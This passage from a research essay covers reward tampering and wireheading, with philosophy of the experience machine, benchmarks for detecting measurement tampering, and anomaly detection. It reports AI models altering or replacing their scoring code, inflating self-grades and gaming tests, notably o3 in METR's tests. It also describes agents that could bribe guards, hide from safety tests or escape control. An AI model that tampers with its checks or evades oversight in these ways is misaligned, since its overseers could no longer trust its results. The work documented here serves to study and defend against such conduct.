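The fifth assumption is also open to doubt because taking over the world is very hard. Cohen agrees that it is hard, and thinks it possible, though unlikely, that sufficiently advanced agents are 80 years away. He doubts that the argument applies to weaker agents, which would expect people to shut them down if they did anything that looked bad. If weaker agents behave well for that reason, their good behaviour is poor evidence about stronger ones.

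People might also try to win the contest in the sixth assumption by using other advanced agents as guards. Cohen replies that a stronger agent could offer the guards maximum reward forever if they let it proceed, and that they would have no reason to refuse. This reply assumes the guards also maximise reward. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, he says overseers trained to imitate people would be completely different, because they would behave much like a human organisation.

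### A proposal to ban some agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) extends the concern from reinforcement learning to "long-term planning agents", algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long horizon. The paper proposes that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, strictly control the resources for building them, and make reporting mandatory.

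CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) argues that safety tests can't replace a ban, because a test of whether an agent would escape human control might give it the opportunity to do so. Developers could put the agent in a simulation instead, but an agent that recognised the test would have reason to behave well until its release. Cohen warns that this kind of test could work for years, with hundreds of papers to support it, and then fail on the first agent to recognise it.

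The definition covers harmless agents as well as dangerous ones. Cohen says that some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody yet knows how to make them. He proposes that regulators use measurable proxies for capability and relax the rules once developers can show that an agent is safe. He accepts that the rules would also cover some safe systems. *Position* (2025), also on regulating AI agents, argues that limits on computing power are insufficient and that rules should be based on the sequences of actions agents carry out autonomously.

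## Whether wireheading is bad for the one who does it

An agent that takes everyone's energy to guard its reward harms other people. A separate question is whether wireheading also harms the one who does it. Philosophers have mostly asked this about human beings, and they usually start from a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* in 1974.

Nozick imagined a machine that can give you any experience you like. You seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. In the 1974 version, you come out every two years to choose your next experiences. In the 1989 version, you plug in for life and don't remember doing so. Other people can use machines too, so nobody needs you to stay behind.

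Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, because he thought they want to do things, be a certain kind of person and be in contact with reality. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* quotes his description of someone in the tank as an "indeterminate blob", who is not brave, kind or witty.

### The argument against hedonism

Hedonism about well-being is the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. It concerns a person's own good, so a hedonist can still think that she ought to give up some of it for others. The argument from the experience machine goes roughly as follows, with the second and third steps close to the wording of Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*:

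1. If hedonism is true, a life in the machine is better for you than a less pleasant life outside it.
2. When told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality to the machine.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them in itself.
4. The best explanation of that is that contact with reality is good in itself for the person who has it.
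5. So hedonism is false.

The third and fourth steps fail if someone finds a better explanation. A stricter version would claim that reality must be valuable because most people value it, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that most people also value wealth, which doesn't mean that those who don't are wrong. If the experience machine argument works, it refutes every theory on which only mental states matter to well-being.

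### False experiences and bare pleasure

The experience machine gives its user a false world. But an electrode like the ones Olds and Milner put in rats only stimulates the brain's reward system, so a person with one could know exactly what was happening to her. The three main accounts of well-being treat the two cases differently.

| Account | What makes a life go well | Experience machine | Bare stimulation |
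|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure and the absence of pain | Good, if pleasant enough | Just as good, if equally pleasant |
| Desire satisfaction | Getting what you want | Bad for someone who wants real friends, good for someone who wants only the experiences | Bad for someone who wants more than pleasure, good for someone who wants nothing else |
| Objective list | Goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, whether or not you want them | Pleasure, but few of the other goods | Pleasure, and possibly none of the other goods |

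The objection that the user is deceived applies to the experience machine but not to the electrode. The objection that she does nothing and is no particular kind of person applies to both, but it is harder to answer for the electrode, because someone in the machine still thinks, makes plans and feels grief. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford philosophy blog, argues that a person could really climb a virtual Kilimanjaro, with all the planning, skill and risk that this involves. The post concludes that the flaw in hedonism, if there is one, is that it leaves out goods other than pleasure, many of which are available inside the machine. Electrode stimulation alone offers no activity comparable to the climb.

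Some theories that count only mental states also treat the two cases differently. Suppose well-being consists in believing that you have what you want. The machine supplies that belief, but an electrode that produces only pleasure does not.

Philosophers usually assume that desire theories escape Nozick's objection, because most people want to live in the real world. Bramble (2016) questions this in *The Experience Machine*. A minority of people do want to plug in, and a desire theorist has to say that the machine would be good for them. Stimulation could also change what a person wants. If she now wants friends but would want only more current once the electrode was on, the theorist has to decide which desires count.

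### Asking people

Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a computer program, and asked whether they wanted to be unplugged. One group heard nothing about their real lives, another heard that they were really in a maximum security prison, and a third heard that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had 24 students.

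Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios each. Seventy-nine students considered Nozick's original offer, and 77 considered a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and enjoyed the machine far more. Those 77 had to say whether the machine or reality would be better for Boris himself from now on, ignoring everyone else.

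Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel better without changing their perception of the world.

| Scenario | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|
| Weijers, Nozick's offer | 16% |
| De Brigard, real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard, real life in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, real life in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, Boris | 55% |
| Hindriks and Douven, machine | 29% |
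| Hindriks and Douven, pill | 53% |

The pill is closer to bare stimulation than to the experience machine. About half the participants accepted it, but a pill leaves the rest of a person's life in place. In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Inglis (2021) asked students at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that produces a constant, heroin-like high and no other experience. Only 5.3% thought this a good future to aim for. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Inglis asked about the whole world and so may have prompted moral judgements. But they suggest that many people welcome extra pleasure and object when it replaces everything else.

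### Status quo bias

De Brigard attributes his results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. People who refuse to enter the machine because they value reality should also want to leave it, yet many of his students would have stayed. If they were simply attached to the life they knew, the third step of Nozick's argument loses its support.

De Brigard's results are weaker than some summaries suggest. The often-quoted figure of only 13% choosing reality comes from the prison version, in which reality was also much less pleasant. When students knew nothing about their real life, 54% chose to leave the machine, although a strong status quo bias should have kept most of them in it. With 24 students, the margin of error on that figure runs from about 35% to 72%. He also didn't test Nozick's own offer on the same students. When he stressed in another version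 that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59% preferred to stay.

Basil Smith objected in 2011 that leaving the machine also means losing everyone you know in it. It isn't obviously irrational to want to keep your family. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers used online samples to test how much relationships matter. When he offered a place in a machine, 42% of 140 people thought they should accept. When he added that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% of 101 people thought so. Family and friends therefore seem to be much of what people value in reality.

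Weijers's slides also show how much each change between his version of Nozick's offer and the case of Boris raised the share of people choosing the machine. Removing distracting details added about 16 percentage points, and asking about a stranger added about 12. Splitting the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality, the step aimed most directly at status quo bias, added about 12 more. Distracting details matter because people often ignore the rules of a thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine will break down. Guido Löhr found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople ignored the rules in this way, and he argues in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* against the view that philosophers are immune to these biases.

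The surveys undermine the claim that nearly everyone prefers reality however much pleasure they would give up, but they don't show that reality has no value in itself, as hedonism requires. In the case of Boris, 45% of students chose reality for him although his life there would be much less enjoyable. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the other 55% may have thought that so much pleasure outweighed the value of reality. Weijers concludes that his scenario provides no strong evidence for or against theories that count only mental states.

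### Hedonist replies and identical lives

A hedonist can also accept that people want contact with reality but deny that this desire is evidence of what is good for them. In *In Defense of Happiness* (2000), Matthew Silverstein argues that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who turn down the more pleasant life are a counterexample to any theory that people pursue only pleasure. But Silverstein's argument requires only that the desire for pleasure shaped how people's other desires formed. People may have come to want real friends because real friends usually bring pleasure, and now want them even when a machine would bring more. He still has to explain why a desire formed this way isn't evidence of what is good for a person.

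Roger Crisp, another hedonist, similarly suggests that the belief that achievement is good in itself began in social practices that were useful to our distant ancestors, so it may persist whether or not it is true. An opponent could give much the same explanation of the belief that pleasure is good, since pleasure also helped our ancestors survive.

Crisp states the challenge to his own view without asking whether anyone would plug in. He compares two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside. In one, a person writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and finds love. In the other, she is in a machine and only seems to herself to do these things. Hedonists have to say that the two lives are equally good for her. Eden Lin (2016) argues that philosophers should use the machine in this way. The comparison doesn't require anyone to predict what people would choose or to leave a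 familiar life, and the two lives differ only in their relation to reality.

Rowland gave 81 people a version of this in which Boris would be equally happy in either life, and 73 chose reality for him. Rowland did not offer "it makes no difference" as an answer, but asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 gave an explanation that fitted it.

Critics call this the freebie problem. Suppose you are 99% sure that only pleasure matters. If both lives contain the same pleasure, you should still choose the real one, because you give up no pleasure and there is a 1% chance that it is better. A choice between equally pleasant lives therefore can't show how much people value reality, or even whether they are confident it has value. The problem is less serious for Lin's version, which asks people to judge the lives instead of choosing between them. But Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek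 and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgement influences this comparison too, since the real novelist and scientist benefits other people and her double does not.

Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, starts from what he calls the experience requirement, the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what that being experiences. This principle implies that the two lives are equally good, so anyone who is sure that the real life is better has a reason to reject it.

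### Wanting and liking

All these arguments assume that the machine or electrode gives great pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown why compulsive self-stimulation is poor evidence of that. He distinguishes wanting, the motivational pull of a reward, from liking, the pleasure of receiving it. Rats lick their lips at the taste of sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do, so experimenters can measure liking separately from what the animal seeks. Berridge and Terry Robinson found that rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped seeking food and would have starved, but still reacted normally to the taste of sugar. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein reported that stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat more without making them react as if the food tasted better.

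A rat that keeps pressing a lever therefore wants the current but may not enjoy it. A few human cases point the same way. In the 1960s and early 1970s the psychiatrist Robert Heath let patients in New Orleans stimulate their own brains. One said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but that he could never reach it, however frantically he pressed the button. Another pressed his button up to 1,500 times in three hours and protested when Heath's team took it away. He reported pleasure and arousal, but we can't infer how much pleasure he felt from how often he pressed. That experiment is now notorious because Heath was trying to change the man's sexual orientation.

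Russell Portenoy and colleagues (1986) described a woman whose thalamic electrode, implanted to treat chronic pain, also produced erotic sensations. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

These cases involve only a few ill people with electrodes in different places, so they don't rule out that stimulation can produce great pleasure. But they show that wireheading can be bad even by a hedonist's standard, if the craving is strong and the pleasure slight. The woman's case is also a problem for desire theorists, because she strongly wanted the current and also wanted her family to stop her. They need some way of ranking desires to determine which of these it would have been good for her to get.

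### A mistake, a bias or a preference

Scott Alexander brought Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking into the debate on the forum LessWrong in *Are Wireheads Happy?* (2010), where he questioned whether people who stimulate themselves compulsively enjoy it. But if people can want what they won't enjoy, they can also fail to want what they would enjoy very much, so their reluctance to wirehead is poor evidence that it would feel bad.

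Many people who would refuse wireheading don't claim that it would feel bad. In the LessWrong post *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky considers a pill that gives a scientist the joy of discovery without any discovery. He wouldn't take it, because he also wants the discovery to be real. His preference is about the world, like that of an agent that wants diamonds in the vault rather than a picture of them. Knowing that he would be happy with the pill afterwards gives him no reason to change his mind, since a strong enough drug could make him happy with almost anything.

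De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes much of the reluctance to enter an experience machine to status quo bias and risk aversion, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. Status quo bias may well explain why some people refuse, but it is a less convincing explanation for someone who would also choose to leave a pleasant machine she had lived in all her life, because the machine is her status quo.

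A hedonist can accept that a scientist's preference to refuse the pill is sincere and reasonable and still think that refusing makes her life worse. Parents give up sleep for their children without thinking that they benefit from losing it, and the scientist might refuse the pill for the sake of science in the same way. To refute the hedonist, Nozick's defenders have to show that refusing is better for the scientist herself.

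## Tampering with measurements in outcome-based training

Developers who train a language model want real results, like a scientist who refuses the pill because she wants a real discovery, not just the feeling of one. But in outcome-based training, developers can only base rewards on their measurements. They use this kind of training when people can't judge each step of the work, which MONA requires its overseer to do.

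Suppose developers train a model to repair a program that calculates wages. After each attempt they run three tests, for ordinary hours, overtime and tax, and reward the model if all three pass. The model can earn the reward by repairing the program, or by rewriting the function that compares each calculated wage with the expected one so that it always reports a match. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, call the second method measurement tampering, which means corrupting several measurements so that they report an outcome that didn't happen. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, it is input tampering if the tests only supply information to the reward function, and reward-function tampering if the tests are part of that function.

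### Real and fake passes

Roger and colleagues assume that developers have two sets of examples. In the trusted set, people understand the code well enough to rule out tampering, perhaps because the model was still imitating human programmers when it wrote the code. In the untrusted set, the model has since trained for reward, and nobody can tell how its code passes the tests. An untrusted example that passes all three tests is a real positive if the program is correct and a fake positive if it is wrong, but developers see the same test results in both cases.

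Roger and colleagues evaluate a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen real positive a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. They exclude correct programs that fail a test, because withholding a reward from good code does less harm than rewarding bad code.

The trusted set contains no fake positives for the detector to learn from. To label fake positives, developers would need another measurement, which the model might also be able to tamper with.

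### Passing for a different reason

A model that can predict the test results may already contain the information the developers need. To predict three passes for a wrong program, it probably has to represent the change to the comparison function. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the problem of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge". Training on people's labels may not solve it, because the labels fit "people think the program is correct" just as well as "the program is correct", much as the jeweller's ratings fitted diamonds on camera.

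Paul Christiano proposed another approach in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Developers first look for an explanation of how the model's internal computation leads it to predict passes on the trusted examples. For example, the model might work out what the wage program returns and find that this matches the expected wage. When the model predicts three passes for a new program, the developers check whether the same explanation applies. If the code has overwritten the comparison function, the explanation fails because the prediction no longer depends on the wages.

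This method looks for unusual processing of an input, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. A strange but correct repair could therefore go unflagged, because its measurements would look good for the normal reason. The proposal depends on an exact definition of "explanation", which Christiano did not yet have. He also thought there was a good chance that nobody could find the explanations in practice.

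A second difference between real and fake positives, according to Roger and colleagues, is that failed tampering can leave evidence. If the model corrupts the overtime and tax tests but misses the one for ordinary hours, a wrong program might pass two tests and fail the third. An honest attempt that goes badly should fail all three, at least if the measurements are good enough.

### Four datasets and their results

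Roger and colleagues built four datasets to test these ideas. They wrote or generated the fake positives themselves instead of training a model to tamper.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond object stays in a Python list | The list's greatest shine, greatest hardness and printed contents | Code removes the diamond and fakes all three readings |
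| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transaction records, as predicted by GPT-4 | The AI deceives the auditor all three times |
| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Whether the edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions trigger similar edits |
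| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Between 5 and 10 tests | A wrong program passes every test |

The trusted examples were simpler than the rest. In the function dataset, they were programs of at most four lines. The diamond dataset had 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples, and 10% of the untrusted ones were fake positives.

The most successful method overall was probing for evidence of tampering. Applied to the wage program, it would work as follows:

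1. Train a language model to predict the test results from the code.
2. Train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones with mixed test results.
3. Use the probe to score the untrusted examples that pass every test.

The method assumes that mixed results come from tampering that partly failed, and that successful tampering looks similar inside the model. Its AUROC on the diamond dataset was 0.93. A "dirtiness" probe, trained to tell trusted passes from untrusted ones, scored 0.91. This probe relies on fake passes looking stranger than real ones.

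A third method, exclusion fine-tuning, scored 0.89. It trains the model to predict both individual test results and whether all the tests pass. For the second prediction, it leaves out untrusted examples where all the tests pass, so that the model doesn't learn to associate tampering with passing every test. Training the model on only the second prediction, with the same examples left out, scored 0.90, so Roger and colleagues doubt their explanation of why the full method worked.

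Developers also have to decide which scores are too low to reward. In one test on the diamond dataset, Roger and colleagues set this threshold without using true labels, aiming to let through 5% of fake positives. The first two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%, and these fake positives would still earn a reward.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how many diamond detectors came close to matching a probe trained on the true labels. One passage says none did, while a summary table says four did. The accompanying forum post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, is more cautious, saying that no method reliably matched training on the true labels.

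The other datasets were harder. Probing for evidence was again the best method on the stories and the text properties, but it scored well below the probe with true labels. On the stories, some simple methods scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank fake positives above real ones. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest ones.

The dataset is a poor test of tampering, so that last result is weak evidence against the wage program. In one example, a function should add two numbers, and its tests check that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. A function that doubles the first number passes both. Nothing has corrupted the tests, so Everitt and colleagues would call this gaming rather than tampering. The models also predicted the test results poorly, which gave the detectors less information to use.

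The good results on the diamond dataset call for similar caution. Roger and colleagues replaced the Python keywords and other common words in the code with random letters, and the detectors did about as well. They take this as a hint that the models mostly relied on patterns in the data rather than knowledge of Python. Such patterns may not exist in code that a model writes to earn reward.

### When the internal difference is missing

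Mixed test results are good evidence of tampering only if they are rare without it, and wage programs often produce them through ordinary bugs. A mistake in the overtime rule makes one test fail and leaves the other two passing, so a probe trained on mixed results would learn to recognise bugs instead of tampering. All three tests could also pass on a broken program that had tampered with nothing, if a fault made the test software report yesterday's results. The reward would be just as false as one obtained by tampering, but a detector that looked for signs of deliberate interference might miss it.

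The model may also never work out whether the program is correct. It could predict each test separately by checking only the lines of code that the test runs. Real and fake positives would then involve the same kind of computation, and there would be no "normal reason" to find. Everitt and colleagues' belief-based rewards have a similar weakness because they work only if the agent's beliefs contain the relevant information.

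A probe can also find the wrong information. When Roger and colleagues added a note to one variant of the stories saying whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, the probe for evidence failed. They think it learned "the auditor will find evidence" instead of "someone has tampered", and these differ in the cases that matter, where the tampering succeeds. Training the whole model to predict the evidence, without first training it on the measurements, worked much better, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 in some versions.

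*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a later post about the same work, compares measurement tampering with the broader problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor. It argues that tampering should be easier to handle because the wrong labels arise in a particular way that may show up in the model's internals, but concedes that nobody has defined this structure precisely enough to tell whether a given dataset has it. One commenter objected that some tampering has no clear boundary. Overwriting a reward is a distinct strategy, but pleasing a user can gradually become manipulating her, and the model's internals may change just as gradually.

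### Later tests of anomaly detection

The research group EleutherAI tested mechanistic anomaly detection on models that it had made "quirky". The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained detectors on easy Alice questions and tested whether the detectors could pick out Bob's answers to harder ones.

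The best detector averaged an AUROC of 0.936 for Mistral 7B but only 0.791 for Llama 3.1 8B. It had seen the test questions, without labels, as well as trusted examples. Detectors that had seen only trusted examples did somewhat worse, but their scores better indicate whether developers could catch a new kind of tampering the first time it happened. For Llama, average scores on non-arithmetic questions were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks.

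One result supports the idea behind the method. For Mistral, the best detector still scored 0.926 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, so it was responding to something other than a wrong answer. That could be the different method of answering or just the name. When Johnston and colleagues used more names to make them a less obvious clue, detection became harder on most datasets.

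EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that methods estimating how parts of the model affect its answer did not consistently beat simpler ones that use only activations. Different detectors also tended to fail on the same datasets, so combining them may add little. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that detection worked well when the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart, and that they were closer together in Llama. The Llama models still behaved differently for the two names, so a clear difference in behaviour doesn't guarantee an internal difference that these detectors can find.

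None of these models tampered with anything. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is more realistic. It contains 10,919 records of 21 models working on software and research problems, and concentrates on reward hacking and deliberate underperformance. In some runs METR told the model to misbehave, while in others the model did so unprompted. METR found the unprompted cases through unusual scores, keyword searches and manual review. These cases may be easier to detect than the ones METR missed, so a detector that does well on them might not find the rest.

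### Redundant and hidden sensors

Adding tests helps if the model has to corrupt each one separately. Suppose the wage program is wrong, and each attempt to corrupt a test works 90% of the time, independently of the others. With three tests, all of them pass in 73% of cases, and almost all the other cases give mixed results. With ten tests, all of them pass in only 35% of cases. But if every test uses the same comparison function, the model has to make only one change. If that change works 90% of the time, all the tests pass in 90% of cases, however many there are.

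Redundancy therefore protects against tampering only if the measurements don't share a component that the model can corrupt. Everitt and colleagues' majority vote similarly required that most of the reports come from uncorrupted states. The same problem arises with physical sensors. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) tested ways to detect false data from pedestrian-counting sensors. Detectors that relied only on statistical irregularities did much worse when the false readings agreed with one another.

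Shared components also leave fewer examples for training the probe for evidence, because tampering that always succeeds completely produces no mixed results. Roger and colleagues suggest having people write examples of partial tampering, or training a copy of the model to tamper in a safe setting. Mixed results may also have a harmless cause. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which uses disagreement between several AI judges to choose training prompts, warns that judges may disagree most about answers that are simply longer.

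A hidden sensor is one that the model can't anticipate or reach. A secret fourth test would not help if it used the corrupted comparison function. An accountant who ran the program on her own computer and checked ten wages by hand would catch the error, because her check doesn't rely on anything the model tampered with.

*SciCheck* (2026) illustrates how much an independent check can add when people submit fabricated records of training runs. When detectors saw only the submitted statistics, the probability that they rated a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one was at most 0.56. *SciCheck* therefore adds a spot-check of ten segments of each run. If half the segments were false and the check chose ten at random, the chance of missing the fabrication would be at most 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, assuming the check recognises every false segment it examines.

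Spot-checks suit frequent errors, because developers can correct the model after finding a few. They are much less useful against a rare action that does serious harm the first time. The probes need only the code and the model's predictions, so developers could apply them before running the code. Roger and colleagues warn that this would require very reliable predictions and detection, which their methods don't provide. They also didn't test whether the probes would keep working if a model trained against them, and the detector in REALab failed under such training.

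Good measurements may not exist for many tasks. Roger and colleagues think that tampering detection would let people oversee most work whose results are concrete and appear soon. A reviewer of their post doubted that anyone could build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want advanced AI to do. Wages are a favourable case, because an accountant can recalculate them. If a model proposed a research programme that might take ten years to produce useful results, no measurement available at the time could show whether the programme was good, even without tampering.

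## Tampering in trained systems

Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the tampering in their benchmarks, so their results don't show whether training would produce it. The theorems about tampering don't settle this either, because they concern agents that choose the best action for a stated objective. Deep learning instead adjusts a neural network so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. The resulting policy may never compare tampering with doing the task as intended.

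### Whether training produces agents that want reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that model-free policy-gradient methods will not generally produce an agent that pursues reward for its own sake. These methods reinforce behaviour directly instead of planning with a model of the world. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

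Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Just before each reward, the robot recognises trash, picks it up and carries it, so training strengthens the computations behind those actions. It isn't thinking about the button, so training doesn't strengthen any desire to press it. The robot may later learn that the button causes its reward, but that knowledge alone doesn't give it a reason to take control of the button. If it cares about clearing trash, it has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead. The realistic agent keeps its utility function for the same reason.

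Turner argues that training need not favour reward optimisers, even though it selects agents that get a lot of reward, because it selects equally for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red things. He also doubts that proofs of convergence to an optimal policy apply to real agents, because they require far more exploration than a real agent would survive. He accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but knows of no trained system that approaches AIXI.

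*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the optimization target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is most convincing for agents that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. These agents are outside the stated scope of Turner's essay.

Language models raise another difficulty because they have read about reward and graders before their reinforcement learning begins, whereas Turner's robot forms its habits before it knows about the button. Training can therefore reinforce a language model's thoughts about reward. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not analysed this case, and he has since withdrawn the argument that such thoughts would come too late. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training might favour them because a single goal that applies in every context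 gets reinforced more often than a rule for one kind of task.

Successful tampering is consistent with both views, since an agent may edit a test from habit or because it wants the reward. An agent acting from habit should use tricks that resemble those that worked in training, and may use them even where it gains nothing. An agent that wants the reward should look for new exploits in unfamiliar settings and change its behavior if it comes to believe its grader rewards something else.

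### Gridworlds

In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments for reinforcement learning agents. Several keep a hidden score for the intended task alongside the observed reward. One is Tomato Watering, the tampering task with the bucket.

In the text version, GPT-5-mini's observed reward of 13.26 was well above its hidden score but far below the maximum observed reward of about 55, so the model can't have been using the bucket consistently. Çağatan and Zhao never trained a model on this task, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn from training on the observed reward.

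A good hidden score can also mislead. In a task about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a hidden score of 41.27, close to the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. When it walked onto the tile and was shut down, it concluded that it had picked up the object.

Çağatan and Zhao did train smaller Qwen models on four other gridworlds. In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction and is supposed to complete laps. The two largest models learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Completing laps would have earned about 50 in observed reward. This is gaming rather than tampering, but it shows that a model can learn an exploit that isn't the best way to earn observed reward. The models found the nearby reward immediately,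 and training reinforced that behavior before they had tried a full lap. In another gridworld, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit.

### An exploit that does not pay

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with an agent that could tamper. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It also has three needs, for exploring, grasping and opening, which start at 0.5 each and grow over time. At each step it earns

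(sum of squared needs before the step) − (sum of squared needs after it).

Picking up the key relieves one need, and opening the door relieves another. The agent can also take an action that sets all three needs to zero. This is input tampering, because it falsifies the needs the reward function takes as input.

The needs start with a total of 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Over an episode, the reward for relieving them adds up to the starting total minus the final total, so the agent can earn at most 0.75 this way, however often it tampers. Solving the puzzle quickly earns a separate reward of almost 1. The best plan is to tamper once or twice and still solve the puzzle.

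The trained agents did not find this plan. Across four settings, 71 of 80 training runs without the tampering action solved the puzzle, but only 2 of 80 runs with it did. The table shows the results for one setting, with 20 runs in each condition.

| What the agent could earn | Runs that solved the puzzle |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Task reward and relief of needs, no tampering action | 20 of 20 |
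| The same, with free tampering | 1 of 20 |
| The same, with tampering at a cost of 0.01 each time | 3 of 20 |
| The same, with tampering at a cost of 0.1 each time | 20 of 20 |

The agents with free tampering made choices that stayed close to random, and they tampered on about 6% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent acting at random. Metoyer therefore describes the result as a failure to learn the task rather than as learned tampering. One likely reason is that an agent whose needs are already near zero earns almost nothing for picking up the key or opening the door, so it loses the rewards that had guided it through the puzzle. The option to tamper can therefore ruin training even when an ideal agent would still do the task.

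### Models that grade themselves

Tampering was easier for models that Africa and Ting trained to grade their own answers, because the models only had to write a high grade. When the grade set the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05. In a control with an external reward and no self-grading, the quality was about 0.20. The effect depended on the task and the model. Mistral-7B, for example, still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

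The training method can explain this without assuming that the model desires reward. It reinforces outputs whose reward exceeds the recent average. High grades exceed the average at first, so the model learns to give them more often. Once it gives nearly every answer the top grade, good and bad summaries earn the same reward, so training no longer teaches it to summarise. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also includes self-evaluation and reward tampering among its four games with loopholes, and reports that models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being instructed to.

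### Models that change their scoring code

Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran an early test of whether milder exploits lead to tampering, in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained language models on a series of tasks that could be gamed, starting with flattery and ending with altering a checklist. They then let the models edit the code that computed their reward, which no earlier task had involved. Tampering emerged without direct training, but in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

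A year later, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described similar behaviour in models trained for ordinary use. In one test, OpenAI's o3 replaced the program that evaluated its answers with one that always gave a perfect score. In another, it changed how the scoring code compared two values, so that any answer would match the correct one.

METR found that an early version of o3 exploited the scoring or the task set-up in 0.7% of runs on one large collection of tasks. On a second collection, the rate was more than 43 times as high, and o3 exploited one task in every run. METR suggests this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function in the second collection, although those tasks may also have been harder. The counts include exploits other than tampering, such as finding stored answers, and METR thinks it may have missed many cases.

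The model could usually recognise the problem. After one such plan, METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. In another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. People who took METR's tests almost never did anything similar, even though they could earn money for a high score.

METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests, and treats its behaviour as evidence of what earlier training taught it. In one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist, which looks like a habit from training. However, a reward-seeking model that mistook the test for training might act the same way.

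### The Hugging Face incident

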